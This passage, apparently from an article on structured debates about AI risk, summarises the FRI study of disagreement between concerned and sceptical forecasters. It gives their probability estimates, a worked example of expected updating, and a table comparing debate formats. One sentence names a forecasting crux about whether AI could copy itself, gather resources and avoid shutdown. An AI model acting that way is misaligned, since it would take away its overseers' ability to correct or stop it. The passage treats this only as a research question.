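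FRI followed the tournament with a smaller study, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical worked together to find out why they disagreed. The table shows each group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
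| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The participants also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. FRI scored each one by how much it could be expected to narrow the gap between the groups. Forecasters can expect new evidence to shift someone else's probability on average, though not their own.

Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20% and thinks some event is 60% likely. The forecaster would raise the estimate to 24% if the event happened and lower it to 14% if it did not. A sceptic who thinks the event is only 5% likely expects the worried forecaster to end up at about 14.5% on average. The gap is expected to shrink because the two disagree about the event as well as the risk. Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a useful bet because they gave different probabilities to so few events.

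One of the most informative short-term cruxes in the FRI study was whether an organisation such as METR would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point, or 5%.

This result may not carry over to timelines. A forecast like a 20% risk of catastrophe by 2100 can't be tested directly, and it depends on many things that nobody can observe by 2030, such as whether people will keep control of far more capable systems. The remote-jobs question concerns AI's abilities alone, and some of the disputed dates are only a few years away, so Kokotajlo's four-year median can be tested directly.

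### The formats compared

| Exchange | Moderator | Shared question | Stated numbers | Forecasts repeated at the end | Checkable predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong dialogue, 2023 | Habryka | Remote jobs and energy use | Full distributions | No | Six dated stages, loosely worded |
| MIRI conversations, 2021 | Soares, for the talks with Ngo | None at first | A few, mostly in comments | No | The olympiad forecast |
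| Cotra and Narayanan, 2025 | None | Whether the outside world limits AI's speed | None | No | Several observations, without probabilities |
| FRI tournament, 2022 | FRI set the stages | Many, mostly about risk | From every participant | Yes | Many short-term questions |
| FRI study of disagreement, 2023 | FRI set the tasks | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | From every participant | Yes | Cruxes due by 2030 |
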